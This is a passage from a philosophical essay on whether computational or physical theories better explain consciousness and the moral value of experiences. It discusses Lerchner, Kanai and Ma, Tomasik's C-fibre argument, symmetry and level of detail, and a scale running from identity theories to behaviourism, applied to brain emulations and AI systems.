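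The argument about causes is no more successful. A neuron fires because its membrane voltage crosses a threshold, and a logic gate in a laptop switches for much the same reason. If this means that pain could have no effects in a laptop, it seems to mean that pain has no effects in a brain either. Lerchner would answer that pain in a brain is part of the physical process, so it has all the effects of that process. But a functionalist can say the same about pain in a laptop.

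### Groupings that a system makes itself

A more direct objection to Lerchner's claim that only a mapmaker can treat different voltages alike is that circuits do this themselves. In a well-made circuit, a gate that receives 2.1 volts does almost exactly what it would have done with 2.0, and it would still do so if everyone who knew the code had died. Living cells have done something similar since long before there were minds. When a cell builds a protein, four different triplets in its genetic message, GGU, GGC, GGA and GGG, all lead it to add the same building block, glycine. No one chose to have the four triplets produce the same result, although biologists did choose the letters used to write them.

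Lerchner allows that nobody in the brain has to choose where to divide up the world, since on his account an organism's metabolism filters a continuous environment into discrete states. If so, a physical system can make distinctions on its own, and he needs to explain why a metabolism can do this but a circuit can't.

Kanai and Ma develop this idea into a form of functionalism. They distinguish three relations that the word "simulation" can blur. A machine simulates a brain if someone interprets its states as representing the brain's. It implements a computation if it meets a counterfactual condition like Chalmers's. It intrinsically realises a computation if, in addition, the states are the system's own, meaning that the differences between them affect how the system behaves when disturbed. They argue that only the third relation matters for consciousness.

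Their earlier work offers a mathematical way to find such states. Two states x and y count as the same if every possible series of later inputs w would produce the same output from both:

x ~ y if and only if b(x, w) = b(y, w) for every w,

where b gives the output. The device that cycles through a, b, c and d shows what this achieves. Three groupings of its states fitted its behaviour, and nothing favoured one of them. Suppose we connect a lamp that lights in states b and d. From a, the lamp will go off, on, off, on, and it will do the same from c. So a and c are the same state, b and d are the same state, and the device is the automaton that alternates between 0 and 1. If the lamp lights only in d, each state leads to a different sequence, and the device is a counter with four values. If the lamp never lights, all four states are the same.

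Choosing an output determines how the states are grouped. But each of the three groupings corresponds to a different lamp, so we still have to choose between outputs. Another limit, which Kanai and Ma recognise, is that counting only the outputs of the whole system makes a giant lookup table equivalent to a brain with the same behaviour. They therefore include disturbances and measurements inside the system. Blocking one loop in a brain, for example, can reveal a structure that the table lacks. The theory of consciousness being tested determines which internal disturbances and measurements are allowed.

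*From Maps to Metabolism*, which defends Lerchner, makes a similar argument against Piccinini's mechanistic account. On its account, real mechanisms limit which computational descriptions fit, but someone still has to choose the system's boundary, its states and the mapping. That is true, and Kanai and Ma haven't eliminated all of these choices. But they have shown that "it's only a simulation" is not enough to rule out experience. A simulated furnace doesn't heat the room because it lacks heat, and someone who denies that an emulated brain is conscious should likewise be able to name the structure or substance it lacks. Kanai and Ma don't claim that present computers have the right structure, and they allow that consciousness might depend on metabolism or electromagnetic fields, in which case an emulation could fail to be conscious.

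### Carving pain fibres out of muscle

Physical theories do better than computational ones only if they avoid these choices. In an essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik tests whether they do, using C-fibres, the standard example of a physical basis for pain. If a creature is in pain whenever its C-fibres fire, someone still has to define what a C-fibre is.

If the right shape is enough to make something a nerve cell, we can find one in any large enough lump of matter, just as we could find a table in a block of marble. We can make it fire by picking out a slightly different outline at each moment. An identity theorist could also require the elements of a living cell, such as carbon, hydrogen and oxygen. That excludes granite but not muscle, since we can invent a mapping that assigns the muscle's atoms to places in a nerve cell. The theorist could then forbid such mappings and require the right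 atoms to actually be in the right places.

| What a C-fibre must have | Where we could still find one |
|---|---|
| The right shape | In any large enough piece of matter |
| The right shape and elements, with positions reassigned | In many kinds of living tissue |
| The right elements in the right positions | In real nerves and very close copies |

Tomasik thinks the last requirement may finally exclude contrived cases. But it also excludes any emulation and any alien with different nerves.

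The identity theorist has an easier reply, which is that a real C-fibre would fire if someone burned the skin at its end, while the outline in the granite would not. But this is the same counterfactual condition that Chalmers uses to exclude the stone. If it is precise enough to identify pain fibres, a functionalist can also use it to identify programs.

### Boundaries and grain in physics

Some physical quantities hardly depend on where we draw boundaries. If two people disagree about whether a splinter belongs to a table, they will disagree slightly about the table's mass, but not about the total mass in the room. Suffering would be as easy to add up as mass if each cubic millimetre of brain had its own amount.

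Symmetry is different, because adding or removing parts can destroy it. The string ABBA reads the same in both directions, but AB, BA and ABBAC do not. If symmetry makes an experience pleasant, we have to know exactly which parts belong to the experience before we can tell how pleasant it is. Integrated information also depends on which parts are included, which is why integrated information theory needs its rule about maxima.

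Symmetry also depends on the level of detail. The exact positions of the molecules in a jar of gas form no regular pattern. But if we average over regions that contain billions of molecules, the density is almost the same everywhere, so the gas looks highly symmetrical. Both descriptions are physical and correct.

Johnson could reply that he is concerned with the symmetry of the object that represents the experience, not of the brain or the gas. In that case his chain has a middle step after all:

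p → m(p) → V(m(p)),

where m(p) is the mathematical object for the physical system p. To find m(p), someone must settle the boundary and the level of detail, as functionalists must when they look for c(p, i). Johnson believes that there is one correct m for every system, waiting for researchers to discover it. That may be so, but the belief doesn't come from physics, and a functionalist could equally believe in one correct computation. Neither has yet shown how to find it.

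Physical theories must also specify which differences to ignore. Suppose we replaced the ordinary carbon in a person's C-fibres with carbon-13, a stable and slightly heavier form. Presumably the pain would stay much the same. If we replaced the fibres with silicon devices that sent the same signals, most identity theorists would say that the pain had gone. Both changes are physical. The natural reason for ignoring the first is that carbon-13 does nearly the same job in the cell, but functionalists give the same reason for ignoring the second. An identity theorist can consistently reply that only sameness of chemistry counts, but we can't derive that criterion from physics alone.

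### A scale from atoms to behaviour

This is why Tomasik thinks functionalism and identity theories differ in degree. A functional description with enough detail requires the same materials as an identity theory, as his example of the decaying carbon-14 showed, while one with very little detail becomes behaviourism. He borrows two intermediate positions from the philosopher Ned Block, who called functionalism "chauvinist" if it requires particular kinds of inputs and outputs and "liberal" if it doesn't.

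| Theory | What another system must share with a person in pain | Would an emulation count? |
|---|---|---|
| Token identity | Everything, since it must be the same event | No |
| Type identity | A physical kind, such as firing C-fibres | No |
| Chauvinist functionalism | The algorithm, with biological inputs and outputs | Only with a biological body |
| Liberal functionalism | The algorithm | Yes |
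| Behaviourism | The outward behaviour | Yes, and so would a lookup table |

A ranking based on token identity, at the top of the table, is almost useless. Tomasik compares token identity to a list of cases that someone has already judged, so it can cover a burn on the list but not one that happens tomorrow. Type identity can cover tomorrow's burn, and other animals if they have C-fibres. Theories further down the table cover more and more systems, including some we may not want to count. Block imagined Bolivia's economy being organised to run a person's program, and a liberal functionalist would have to count it.

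At every level, we have to choose carefully which outputs to count. If only muscle movements count, a paralysed patient who controls a recording device by thought has hardly any outputs. If every physical effect counts, so do the faint electromagnetic fields around a person's head. Tomasik leans towards a loose kind of liberal functionalism, which is concerned with general operations such as planning, learning and avoiding harm, and doesn't require an exact copy of anyone's algorithm.

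He therefore partly agrees with people who say that a digital upload of their brain wouldn't fully be them. The upload would lack many of the brain's finer processes, so a theory that requires those processes excludes it. If such a fine-grained theory requires something that doesn't matter morally, such as the exact chemistry of a cell, it will wrongly rank an emulation in agony as low as an empty spreadsheet. If we followed a theory that is too coarse, we could rescue a machine that feels nothing before a person who is burning.

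*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán et al., 2026) builds a similar scale for assessing AI systems. Its five levels are behaviour, computation, intrinsic causal structure, the whole organism, and the organism together with its environment. The paper places each major theory of consciousness at the level that theory treats as critical. It finds that people who disagree about whether current AI is conscious disagree partly about which level is critical, and not only about what the systems do. Its method combines a person's confidence in each theory with evidence about the system. For someone who is 50% confident that computation is enough for consciousness and 50% confident that a living organism is necessary, an emulated burning worth −400 on the first view and 0 on the second has an expected value of −200.

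That calculation suits Johnson and Lerchner better than Tomasik, because Johnson and Lerchner think there is a truth about experience that we can be uncertain about. Tomasik could use the same numbers, but for him 50% would be how much he cares about each level, not the probability that it is the right one.

### Whether the two rankings differ

In the broad sense, a computation is any lawlike transition, so it needs no alphabet or mapmaker. Lerchner's clock computes in this sense even if nobody can read it. His argument is about the narrow sense, and Tomasik can accept much of it because he also regards algorithms as labels that people apply to physics. They disagree about experience, which Lerchner considers an intrinsic physical fact and Tomasik considers another label.

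If every physical process is a computation in the broad sense, a ranking of one is a ranking of the other. Let W be any function that assigns values directly to physical processes. We can define V by

V(p) = W(p),

and the two will agree about every pair. Replacing "computation" with "physical process" then changes nothing except the word.

W can be a functionalist's value function. Suppose that a brain and its emulation on a laptop both go through a minute of burning. A functionalist sets W at −400 for both because they share a causal pattern, while an identity theorist sets it at −400 for the brain and 0 for the emulation. Both have ranked physical processes directly, without having to say which computation the laptop is really performing. Even if they agree about every voltage and molecule, they disagree about which physical changes leave the value the same, and anyone who starts from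 physics has to answer that question too.

Gamez recommends that we set computational theories of consciousness aside or reinterpret them as physical theories. A functionalist can take the second option and still hold that the emulation can be in pain, by claiming that certain physical patterns of cause and effect are painful in any material that has them. In the narrow sense of "computation", however, ranking computations and ranking physical processes can give different results. Ranking computations must give the same value to two different physical processes that run the same program, and may give two values to one process that runs two programs. Someone who ranks physical processes directly can avoid the second result by giving each process a single value, but must still decide how much each pattern in the process contributes to that value.
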